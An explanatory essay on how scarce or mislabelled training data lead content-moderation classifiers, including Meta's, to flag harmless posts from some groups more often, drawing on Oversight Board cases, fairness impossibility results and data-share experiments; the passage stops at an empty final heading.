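# How Underrepresentation in Training Data Leads Classifiers to Penalise Some Groups and Viewpoints Unfairly

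## How a moderation classifier is trained and what counts as an unfair penalty

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules on what its users post. Facebook and Instagram receive far more posts than people could read, so their owner, Meta, relies on classifiers, which are models that assign an input to a category, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". A classifier learns from training examples that people called annotators have labelled with the category they chose for each one. If a group or a political viewpoint is scarce in the examples, appears there mainly in abusive posts, or has no annotators who share its outlook, the classifier may flag harmless posts from that group or viewpoint more often than other harmless posts, and may also miss abuse aimed at the group.

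### From a poem to a strike

In January 2025, days before protests against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, an Instagram user posted a poem as eight images of text. It criticised the government and the apathy of people who felt safe from its policies. The second image suggested that these people felt safe because they were not a "puto, trava, woman, retiree, or a student". The first two words are slurs for gay men and trans women. A day later, Meta's automated systems picked out that image and sent it to a moderator, who could not see the other seven. The moderator removed it as hateful conduct, the account received a strike, and a second reviewer rejected the user's appeal.

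Meta restored the image only after the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case. The poem fell under Meta's exceptions for slurs used to condemn or empower, according to the Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*. *Board to Examine Removals of Legitimate Speech in Argentinian Political Poem Case* reports that users had viewed the image about 6,000 times and none had reported it. The fourth image also contained a slur, but only one, and the Board's full decision notes that the automated systems did not flag it. That pattern would fit a system that reacts to the words on each image without taking the poem into account, though a single case cannot prove it.

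Training a classifier to raise a flag like this one starts with collecting examples. According to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta trains its classifiers on reports that people have reviewed, and says it selects a broad range of content so that the classifiers also learn from posts that might otherwise escape notice. A collection that starts from reports leans towards posts that somebody objected to. Nobody objected to the poem, so without the automated flag it would have had no obvious way into such a collection as an example of harmless speech.

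The training examples also need labels, and the right label for a slur depends on intent. Meta allows slurs that speakers use about themselves or in an empowering way, provided the intent is clear. A moderator who sees two slurs and one eighth of a poem has little evidence of intent, and the Board called a correct reading "virtually impossible" under those conditions. If the moderator's decision against the poem later served as a training label, the classifier would learn to treat the poem as hateful. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but label bias, meaning errors that run systematically against one group, does not. More examples from the same annotators only reinforce it.

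During training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible across the whole training set. The labels are the only standard of correctness, so reproducing a biased label counts as success. The finished classifier gives each new post a score, typically between 0 and 1, which rises with the post's resemblance to examples that annotators marked as harmful. Even if the classifier receives no information about the author, a spelling or a word can act as a proxy, a feature that reveals group membership without naming it.

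The platform then picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags a post. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless posts. Meta lowered its threshold for content about Israel and Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Its programs then removed a video of a kidnapping and another of the aftermath of a strike near a Gaza hospital. Meta's Oversight Board judged both removals wrong, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*.

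When a classifier flags a post, the system may delete it or send it to a human reviewer. The choice matters. In an earlier case described in the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a nudity classifier deleted a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta improved its detection of such context, which helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of straight to removal in one 30-day period in 2023. After a wrongful removal, the platform may also demote the account's other posts, so that fewer people see them, and strikes can add up to posting restrictions or a disabled account.

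### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a classifier's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful posts that it fails to flag. The invented counts below show both rates for a large group and a small one. They also include precision, the share of flagged posts that were harmful, because Meta publishes that figure.

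| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 900 | 9,900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| **False positive rate** | **0.5%** | **3%** | **0.7%** |
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Harmful posts not flagged | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| **Miss rate** | **20%** | **30%** | **21%** |
| Precision | 95% | 72% | 92% |

Group A loses more harmless posts in total, 45 against 27. But the classifier flags a harmless post from group B six times as often, and this is what makes the penalty unfair: harmless items from one group draw more flags than equally harmless items from another. The test concerns outcomes, so it requires no hostile intent from anyone. Nor does a high number of removals establish unfairness by itself, since groups can differ in their base rate, the share of their posts that really do break the rule. (In the table both base rates are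 10%.)

For an individual user, the gap widens over many posts. If errors are independent and a user writes 50 harmless posts, a member of group A has about a 22% chance of at least one wrongful flag, while a member of group B has about a 78% chance. Where flags count as strikes, the user in group B is much closer to losing their account.

Meta's published figures cannot show such a gap because they are averages over all users. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The table's combined precision is also 92%, despite its sixfold disparity. An earlier summary, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), put wrongful removals at about one in ten of all removals and less than one in a thousand of all posts.

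According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision by having people label a sample of the posts it acted on. Sometimes two people review the same post, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as two were about the Argentine poem. Unless the auditors see more context than the original reviewers did, the audit will count an error that both groups make as a correct removal.

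In a decision on reclaimed terms for LGBTQIA+ people, the Oversight Board held that Meta cannot judge its hate speech enforcement by overall averages alone and must also consider the effects on particular marginalised groups. It drew this principle from an earlier case about a wampum belt, an Indigenous artwork that commemorated the children of Canada's residential schools. According to the Board, Meta's automated systems flagged the artist's post as possible hate speech, and a reviewer removed it the same day.

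### When the classifier misses abuse

A classifier can also make the opposite error and miss content that attacks a group. In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film clip of two men quarrelling over a monkey, with captions identifying the men as Real Madrid and Barcelona and the monkey as young Brazilian footballers. The same month, someone commented on an Instagram video condemning racism in Ireland, writing of the "glorious fun" to come in the street and using monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Twelve people reported the clip and 62 reported the comment. Meta's classifier had classified the clip as harmless and could not identify the comment's language, which was English. Human reviewers left both up on appeal, and a routing fault had at one point sent the Brazilian clip to a reviewer who knew no Portuguese. Meta removed the posts in July, after the Oversight Board selected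 the cases. The Board asked the company to audit its training data for hateful uses of emojis in all languages.

Lowering the threshold for monkey emojis would be a poor remedy. The Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the emoji on each platform and found that most were animal videos, memes and pranks. Some users who appeared to be Black used the emoji about themselves or to describe racism they had experienced. A lower threshold would catch their posts too, so the group that the classifier failed to protect would also lose harmless posts.

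### Three kinds of scarcity

"Underrepresentation" can refer to any of three conditions in the training data, which need different remedies.

A group may supply few examples of any kind, as speakers of languages with little digital text usually do. Amharic has tens of millions of speakers in Ethiopia, yet the Board, in its paper on automation, questions how well a model trained mainly on machine-translated English can follow humour in Amharic.

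Training data may also contain many examples from a group but few harmless ones. "Chamar" is an old caste insult against Dalits in India that many Dalits now use with pride. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five cases in which Meta removed content and restored it after the Board raised the case. One was a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary. The decision does not trace the removal to training data. But if a classifier's training data had included the word almost only in reports of abuse, the classifier would have learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, and thousands more such reports would have strengthened that association.

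Lastly, a group may have few annotators who share its outlook. Outlook and identity overlap but are not the same. For example, a gay annotator may detest every use of a slur that another gay man uses to describe himself.

Each condition can occur without the others. A set of 300 Amharic posts, half of them harmless and all labelled by Amharic speakers who know the context, would have only one problem, its size. A set of 50,000 posts containing "chamar", 49,000 of them abusive and all labelled correctly by Dalit annotators, would be short only of harmless examples. In a third set, half of the 50,000 posts could be harmless, but annotators who did not know the word's reclaimed use have marked nearly all of them as hateful. Someone who counted the labels would wrongly conclude that this set, like the second, had few harmless examples.

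### Moderation at the end of 2026

Much of the research on these errors examined Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. Other developers have used its scores to build their own models. The service closes on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and the company will not help users migrate directly to a replacement.

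Language models are replacing such classifiers. Some are guard models, which developers train specifically to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Others are general models that receive the policy in their instructions. Both are first pretrained on a very large body of mostly unlabelled text, so they need fewer labelled examples for moderation. This could help groups that supply few examples, but it also concentrates the risk. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), points out that most platforms adapt an existing model instead of developing one, so choices made in training that model spread to every platform that uses it.

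On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that over several years it will deploy more advanced AI for enforcement and cut its use of outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The tools build on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). They cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages for Meta's earlier systems. In early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Before deployment, Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and includes fairness among its criteria, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The results Meta chose to publish cover scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech, where reclaimed slurs and coded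 abuse cause problems. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and urged Meta to publish how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

Newer moderation systems can still learn from old human labels. Meta's language models were trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. The models had by then replaced about half of all human review requests, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same reporting, an insider said that the models still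 removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published similar complaints from Meta employees, one of whom called the transition "a mess". Staff said the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up, while some of the remaining human teams had shrunk by a third or a half. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also includes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal.

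Both accounts can be true. Suppose a new system cuts group A's share of the 72 wrongful flags in the table from 45 to 30, while group B's rise from 27 to 33. The total falls by about 13%, to 63, but the smaller group is worse off. The employees' testimony contains no error rates, so it cannot show that anything like this has happened at Meta. Figures broken down by language or region would help settle the question. The Oversight Board asked Meta in 2024 to publish accuracy audits in that form, and noted that by June 2026 the company had yet to share the data.

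## Why learning favours the larger group

A platform-wide average can hide a large gap between groups. Training relies on an average too, and that average can create the gap in the first place. The software minimises the average loss, where the loss on each example is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, split the average by group. For two groups the sum is:

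average error = (A's share × A's error) + (B's share × B's error)

If group A supplies 90% of the training examples and group B supplies 10%, a change that lowers A's error by one percentage point and raises B's by eight still lowers the average error.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the combination of low average loss and high loss for a small group "representation disparity". In a toy problem adapted from the paper, a model must output a single number for everyone. The right answer is −1 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B, who make up 10% of the users. If the loss is the squared distance from the right answer, the best output is −0.8, which gives each member of A a loss of 0.04 and each member of B a loss of 3.24. If the loss is the plain distance, the best output is −1, and B has no influence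 on it until its members outnumber A's.

The weighting does no harm when one rule works for every group. A death threat reads much the same whoever writes it, so examples from group A also teach the model about group B. Problems arise when the same feature means different things in different groups. *How big data is unfair*, an early essay on the problem, gives the example of a classifier that sorts user names into real and fake. A rare name may suggest a fake profile among white Americans, but in some ethnic groups most real names are rare.

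### One word with two meanings

Suppose that two groups use a certain word equally often. In group A, 80% of the posts with the word are harmful. In group B, whose members mostly use it with affection, 20% are. All the labels are correct, but the model's only input is whether a post contains the word. If group B makes up 10% of the data, the harmful share of posts with the word is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. Flagging all of these posts is right 74% of the time and flagging none is right 26% of the time, so training produces a model that flags them all.

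| B's share of the data | Marked posts that are harmful | Best single rule | Correct for A | Correct for B | Correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.4% | Flag all | 80% | 20% | 79.4% |
| 10% | 74% | Flag all | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 40% | 56% | Flag all | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| 60% | 44% | Flag none | 20% | 80% | 56% |

Raising B's share of the data from 1% to 40% does not help B. The rule changes only when B makes up more than half of the data, and then A's abusive posts go through. A larger dataset would not help either, since ten million posts in the same proportions would only make the 74% estimate more precise.

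Suppose one post in ten contains the word, and all other posts are harmless and unflagged. Out of every 100 posts, A has 92 harmless ones, of which two are wrongly flagged, a false positive rate of 2.2%. B has 98 harmless ones, of which eight are wrongly flagged, a rate of 8.2%. B's rate is nearly four times A's, even though B uses the word abusively less often.

If the model has a reliable sign of who is writing, it can learn one rule for A's marked posts and another for B's, and be right 80% of the time in both groups. B's share of the data then hardly matters, as long as there are enough marked posts from B to show that most of them are harmless. If the model simply follows the majority among B's examples, a sample of five will mislead it about 6% of the time, and a sample of 25 less than once in 2,000. Those 25 posts are equally informative whether they make up a tenth of all marked posts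 or one in 100,000. A real classifier has to sort out thousands of words at once and needs far more than 25 examples, but the requirement is still a number of examples, not a percentage of the data.

Most real signs of group membership are unreliable, so a group's share of the data still matters to some extent. Suppose half of B's marked posts contain a distinctive spelling that also appears in 2% of A's. If B makes up 10% of the data, a marked post with this spelling has a 74% chance of coming from B and a 36% chance of being harmful, so the model does not flag it. If B makes up 1%, the same post has a 20% chance of coming from B and a 68% chance of being harmful, so the model flags it, however many examples it was trained on. Even at 10%, the model still flags the half of B's marked posts that lack the spelling, which penalises members of B who write like members of A.

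B's share also matters because developers often add a penalty for complicated rules to the loss, to stop the model from memorising its examples. A separate rule for B cuts the average error on marked posts by 0.6 times B's share, which is six percentage points when B is 10% of the data but only 0.06 points when B is 0.1%. If the penalty for adding the rule is larger than this gain, the model does not learn a separate rule for B.

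A group's share of the data, its absolute number of examples and its visibility to the model are separate conditions, and a dataset can meet one but fail another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that, for risk scores, representative data are often most important when group membership adds information about the outcome. When it adds none, a model trained on enough examples from one group would in theory work for everyone.

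Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, give the general formula behind the spelling example. A model's answer is a mixture of the right answers for each group, weighted by the probability that the case comes from that group. They measured how visible a patient's group is in medical images by training a second classifier to guess the group and recording its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

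The researchers then corrupted the training labels by marking a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. Where the AUC for distinguishing the groups was below 0.9, neither group had a statistically significant drop in accuracy, because the mislabelled images were few and the mislabelled group shared a rule with correctly labelled patients. Where the groups were easier to distinguish, the mislabelled group's accuracy fell and the other group's mostly did not. Being easy to distinguish therefore helps a group when its labels are correct, but makes it more vulnerable to errors in them. The evidence comes from medicine, but the formula is not specific to images.

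In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) prove that when a model's internal representation of two groups is nearly the same among items with the same label, retraining its last layer with different group shares changes a group's accuracy by little more than it changes overall accuracy. Tests on four datasets, including one of toxic comments, fit the theory. This seems to conflict with the marker-word example, where the model cannot distinguish the groups at all, yet B's accuracy rises from 20% to 80% when the shares change.

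The two results differ because of base rates. The proof requires groups that look alike and have similar proportions of harmful items. B's marked posts look exactly like A's but are harmful a quarter as often. So when a group's posts look like everyone else's, whether its small share of the training data hurts it depends on whether its members mean the same thing by the same words, which can't be determined by counting examples.

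Errors can also reduce a group's share of the training data over time. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service that retrains its classifier on whoever is still using it. Two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy. Each round, 1,000 new users joined each group, and users left in proportion to the errors they encountered. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly fewer users, the next classifier was slightly less accurate for that group, and more of its members left. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from that group. Their remedy is to train against the worst case instead of the average. People who keep losing harmless posts on a social network might leave in the same way, though the simulation cannot show that they do.

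### What more examples can fix

The marker-word example assumed that the model had learned the best rule available to it. With few examples it may not even manage that, because a small sample can mislead by chance. Rolf and colleagues describe how a group's error falls as data accumulate:

group's error ≈ a ÷ (own examples)^u + b ÷ (all examples)^v + c

The constants a, b and c and the exponents u and v depend on the task, and in practice on the group. The first part of the error shrinks only with more examples from the group itself, while the second shrinks with more examples from any group, because general features of abuse carry over between groups. The third part, c, is the error that remains however much data of the same kind the developers collect.

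If developers train a separate classifier for each group, b is zero because other groups' data contribute nothing. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model treats it as irrelevant, a is zero and examples from any group are equally useful. Most shared classifiers lie between these extremes. Even the shared part can affect groups unequally. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that data from either group can improve a shared model for both, but the same remaining inaccuracy harms one group more than the other because the groups' inputs differ.

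The formula implies that developers who care only about average error should still give a small group a larger share of the training data than its share of users, provided that its examples are as informative as other groups' are. The model learns more from the thousandth example of a small group than from the hundred-thousandth of a large one. When u is 1, a group that makes up 10% of users should supply 25% of the examples.

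The importance of a group's own examples varies widely between datasets. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five of them. In one, a model sorted pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they move through the air or on land. The fitted exponents for own examples were about 0.5, so quadrupling a group's examples halves the part of the error that depends on them. Pictures from the other group contributed almost nothing. In another dataset, a model predicted the star ratings of book reviews. The exponent for history books was 0.07, so quadrupling the history reviews would cut their part of the error by only 10%, while reviews of any genre helped considerably.

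These fits are better for describing trends than for deciding what data to buy. When Rolf and colleagues used small pilot samples of book reviews to work out the best mix for a set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. The second part of the formula doesn't always hold either, because extra data from a group that differs enough can make a model worse for everybody else. In a collection of skin images from several studies, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

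Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, sort the same errors by cause, and each cause has its own remedy:

- **Variance** is error from the luck of the draw: a different training sample would have produced a different rule. Small groups tend to have more of it, and more examples reduce it.
- **Bias**, in this statistical sense, is the error of a model that gets the rule wrong on average over all possible training samples, usually because it is too simple to fit both groups. A more flexible model reduces it.
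- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available information. Only new information can reduce it, such as the rest of a conversation or the other seven images of a poem.

The gap between two groups' error rates is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. In the marker-word example, the gap counts as bias. The noise is equal because the best group-aware rule would be wrong on 20% of marked posts in both groups. There is no variance to remove because training on a fresh sample would produce the same blanket rule. Collecting more posts in the same proportions would therefore waste money. The model needs a way to distinguish group B's uses of the word from group A's.

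Chen and colleagues tested how much of a gap more data can close. They trained a model on census records, excluding each person's sex, to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. The gap in miss rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they projected that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about four percentage points in miss rates and about eight in false positive rates. For book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately when the book was by a woman than when it was by a man, but they projected that extra examples from the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely.

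The largest group does not always have the lowest error. In a third test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the total and white patients made up 71%. Black patients had a much higher error rate than Hispanic patients, despite a similar death rate (10.9% against 10.3%). Some groups' cases are easier to predict from the notes, and that can outweigh the disadvantage of having few patients in the data.

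### One threshold, two standards

The trained model scores each post, and the platform flags posts whose scores pass a threshold. Scores are calibrated if they match the real frequency of harm, so that 70% of posts scoring 0.7 are harmful. They can be calibrated for all users together but miscalibrated for each group. A model whose only input is the marker word would give every marked post a score of 0.74, which is right for marked posts overall, a little low for A's and far too high for B's.

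A single threshold turns such differences into unequal false positive rates. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 harmless posts and differ only in their scores. In each group, 100 posts have a 60% chance of being harmful and another 100 have an 80% chance, so these batches contain 40 and 20 harmless posts. All other posts score far below the platform's threshold of 0.7. A's scores are calibrated, so the platform flags only the second batch, which includes 20 harmless posts, and the false positive rate is 2%. B's scores are 0.15 too high, so its first batch scores 0.75 and the platform flags that as well. This raises the number of harmless posts flagged to 60 and the false positive rate to 6%. Although the threshold is the same for both groups, the platform flags a post from B if it has at least a 55% chance of being harmful, compared with 70% for a post from A.

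The same thing happens with COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* compares men and women in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with a score of seven, more than 60% of men reoffended, but less than half of women did, about the same rate as men with a score of five. A court that detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. This problem arose because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, and COMPAS did not take sex into account.

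A platform can also change which group loses by moving the threshold. With B at 10% of the data, any threshold below 0.74 flags every post containing the word, and any above it flags none. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.75 would stop the classifier from flagging B's harmless posts, but it would also let through all of the abuse containing the word.

### What base rates can explain

Even calibrated scores and a single threshold usually give unequal false positive rates if the groups' base rates differ. The reason is arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are harmful. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the identity

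FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−miss rate)

where FPR is the false positive rate. It follows from counting. Take 10,000 posts from a group with a base rate of 10%, a PPV of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2. Of the 1,000 harmful posts, the classifier flags 800. Those make up 80% of all flags, so there must be 200 wrongful flags as well, spread over 9,000 harmless posts: 2.2%. With a base rate of 20%, the classifier catches 1,600 of 2,000 harmful posts and wrongly flags 400 of 8,000 harmless ones: 5%. The classifier is equally precise and equally thorough in both groups, yet a harmless post in the second group is more than twice as likely to draw a flag.

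The platform could force the second group's rate down to 2.2%, but if it keeps the PPV at 0.8, the miss rate has to rise from 20% to 64%, which leaves most of the abuse in that group online. If it keeps the miss rate at 20%, it needs a PPV of 0.9 for that group, which requires a better classifier than the other group has.

Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with the same positive predictive value in both groups cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same miss rate in both. The proof settled part of a public dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct.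 In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so if the score was equally reliable for both groups, its false positive rate, its miss rate or both had to differ between them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. In moderation, their three conditions would be calibration within each group, the same average score for harmless posts in both groups, and the same average score for harmful posts in both groups. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

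If a group's scores are calibrated, their overall average equals its base rate, p. Call the average score of harmful posts H and that of harmless posts L. Then p × H + (1−p) × L = p, which rearranges to p/(1−p) = L/(1−H). Two groups with the same H and the same L must therefore have the same p, unless the model is perfect, with H at 1 and L at 0. If H is 0.64, for instance, L must be 0.04 at a base rate of 10% and 0.09 at a base rate of 20%. The result holds for any method of scoring, including human judgement.

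Later work has extended these results and looked for ways around them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that any two of calibration, equal error rates and flagging the same proportion of each group conflict. But *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting criteria at once. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that close approximations need nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so the practical conflict depends on how much inequality counts as close. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal PPV and equal error rates can coexist if people change their behaviour in response to the classifier, because base rates are then no longer fixed.

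For moderation, the size of the effect matters more than the impossibility. At a PPV of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, base rates of 10% and 12% give false positive rates of 2.2% and 2.7%, so a modest difference in base rates cannot explain a sixfold gap. Better classifiers also shrink the effect. With a PPV of 0.98 and a miss rate of 0.02, base rates of 10% and 20% give false positive rates of only 0.22% and 0.5%. The ratio between the groups is unchanged, but a tenth as many people are wrongly flagged. Crime prediction has less room for such gains because it concerns future behaviour, while much of what determines whether a post is harmful already exists when the post appears.

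An unequal false positive rate alone therefore does not show that the training data are at fault. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example from the Broward data. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. A model trained to predict these arrests ranked Black defendants slightly better than white ones, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, but still had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Discarding information about Black defendants would have equalised the rates only by making the model worse for them, lowering their AUC to 0.57, barely better than chance.

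A gap in false positive rates still harms people when differing base rates explain it. Chouldechova shows that if every high-risk score adds a fixed penalty, the difference between groups in the average added penalty for people who did nothing wrong equals that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) nonetheless argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The disagreement is about whether groups are owed the same standard of evidence for every post or the same risk of being wrongly flagged for every harmless user, and a platform usually cannot provide both when base rates differ.

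The direction of a gap in false positive rates is some evidence of its cause. With comparable scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate would normally have the higher false positive rate. In the marker-word example, B has a lower base rate than A (2% against 8%), but its false positive rate is nearly four times as high, and only 20% of its flagged posts are harmful, against 80% of A's. Base rates cannot explain this, so an auditor who saw such figures would have good reason to examine the classifier and its data.

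But the auditor's base rates come from labels, and the labels may share the classifier's errors. Chouldechova raises the same problem for crime, where the police never identify many offenders and the records may miss more of them in one group than in another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Suppose that 1,000 of B's 10,000 posts are harmful, and annotators label them correctly but also mark 1,000 harmless posts as harmful. A classifier trained on these labels flags 800 of the harmful posts, 800 of the mislabelled ones and 400 others. Judged by the labels, B has a base rate of 20%, a PPV of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5%. The identity predicts these figures for a group that breaks the rules twice as often as one with a base rate of 10%. But B's true base rate is also 10%, its true PPV is 0.4, and the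 classifier flags 13% of its harmless posts.

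## Experiments that change a group's share of the training data

A gap in a classifier's error rates between groups can have many causes. To isolate the effect of a group's share, researchers train the same kind of model several times, changing only the mix of training examples, and test every version on the same people. These experiments support underrepresentation as an explanation less than its popularity suggests. Cutting a group's share often does little harm until almost nobody from the group is left, and systematic errors in the labels can do more damage than removing the group altogether. However, some evidence from chest X-rays contradicts this pattern, and very few of the experiments involve moderation.

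### Cutting a group out of the data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, used five tables of data about people or places and two collections of medical images. They removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group's examples from the training data but kept the group in the test data, so that the results would still include it.

Their main measure is the equal-opportunity gap:

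equal-opportunity gap = share of deserving people in the advantaged group whom the model approves − the same share in the disadvantaged group

"Deserving" people are those whose recorded label is the favourable one, such as borrowers who repaid their loans. A gap of 0.08 means the model's approval rate for deserving people is 8 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group. In moderation the favourable label would be "harmless", so the gap would equal the difference between the groups' false positive rates. In the first section's invented example, those rates are 3% and 0.5%, which gives a gap of 0.025. In the medical images the favourable label is the presence of disease, because a diagnosis leads to treatment, so the gap is the difference in miss rates.

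The table shows the average gap over ten runs. For the last column, the researchers left the group in the training data but changed 20% of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones.

| Prediction (disadvantaged group) | All data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| High income (unmarried people) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
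| No reoffending (Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Low crime rate (non-white communities) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment (non-white people) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Good credit (people aged 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chest disease (women) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin tumour (people with very dark skin) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Removing 80% of the women from the income data cut their share from 32% to about 9% but raised the gap by only 0.01, apparently because the more than 2,000 women who remained were enough to keep it from growing much. Removing all the women raised the gap to 0.21. Chest disease was the only other case where removing the whole group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount.

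Unmarried people have the largest gap in the first column, but they make up 52% of the income data, so scarcity cannot explain the penalty against them. A more likely cause is that only 7% of them earn over $50,000, compared with 45% of married people, which makes being unmarried good evidence that a person earns less than that. Removing all unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap, probably because a model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more often.

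Flipping labels did more harm than removing women from the data. Marking one in five high-earning women as low earners widened the gap as much as removing every woman. When the researchers flipped all the favourable labels, the gap reached 0.55 for women's incomes and 0.48 for women's chest diseases.

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two problems by flipping 20% of the labels and comparing a model trained on all of the group's examples with one trained on none of them. Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight cases and widened it slightly in two. They conclude that a group with biased labels may be better off missing from the training data. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so a safer conclusion is that leaving the group out was often no worse. Even so, thousands of extra examples with somewhat biased labels brought the group little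 or no benefit.

As in the tests by Jones and colleagues, label errors did the most damage where the groups were easy to tell apart. The AUC for guessing a person's group was above 0.9 for both income comparisons, the crime data and the X-rays, and these four cases had the widest gaps when all the favourable labels were flipped. For reoffending and employment, the AUC was below 0.7 and the gaps were only 0.15 and 0.09. But because the model could not separate the groups well in these two cases, the flipped labels led it to approve fewer deserving people in both groups.

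None of these tasks is text moderation, so the results may not carry over to it. In tabular data, many relationships hold across groups. For example, more education tends to mean a higher income for both women and men, so a model can learn this rule from one group and apply it to the other. In text, the meaning of a word can differ between groups, as in the marker-word example, and a model trained on one group's examples then learns the wrong rule for the other.

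Ceccon and colleagues call the test data unbiased only in the sense that they are random samples of the original records. If those records already contained biased labels, the first column would not show the full gap. The researchers also warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good data from a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using those data first to test the model, because a developer without them cannot discover the penalty.

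### A handful of dialect examples

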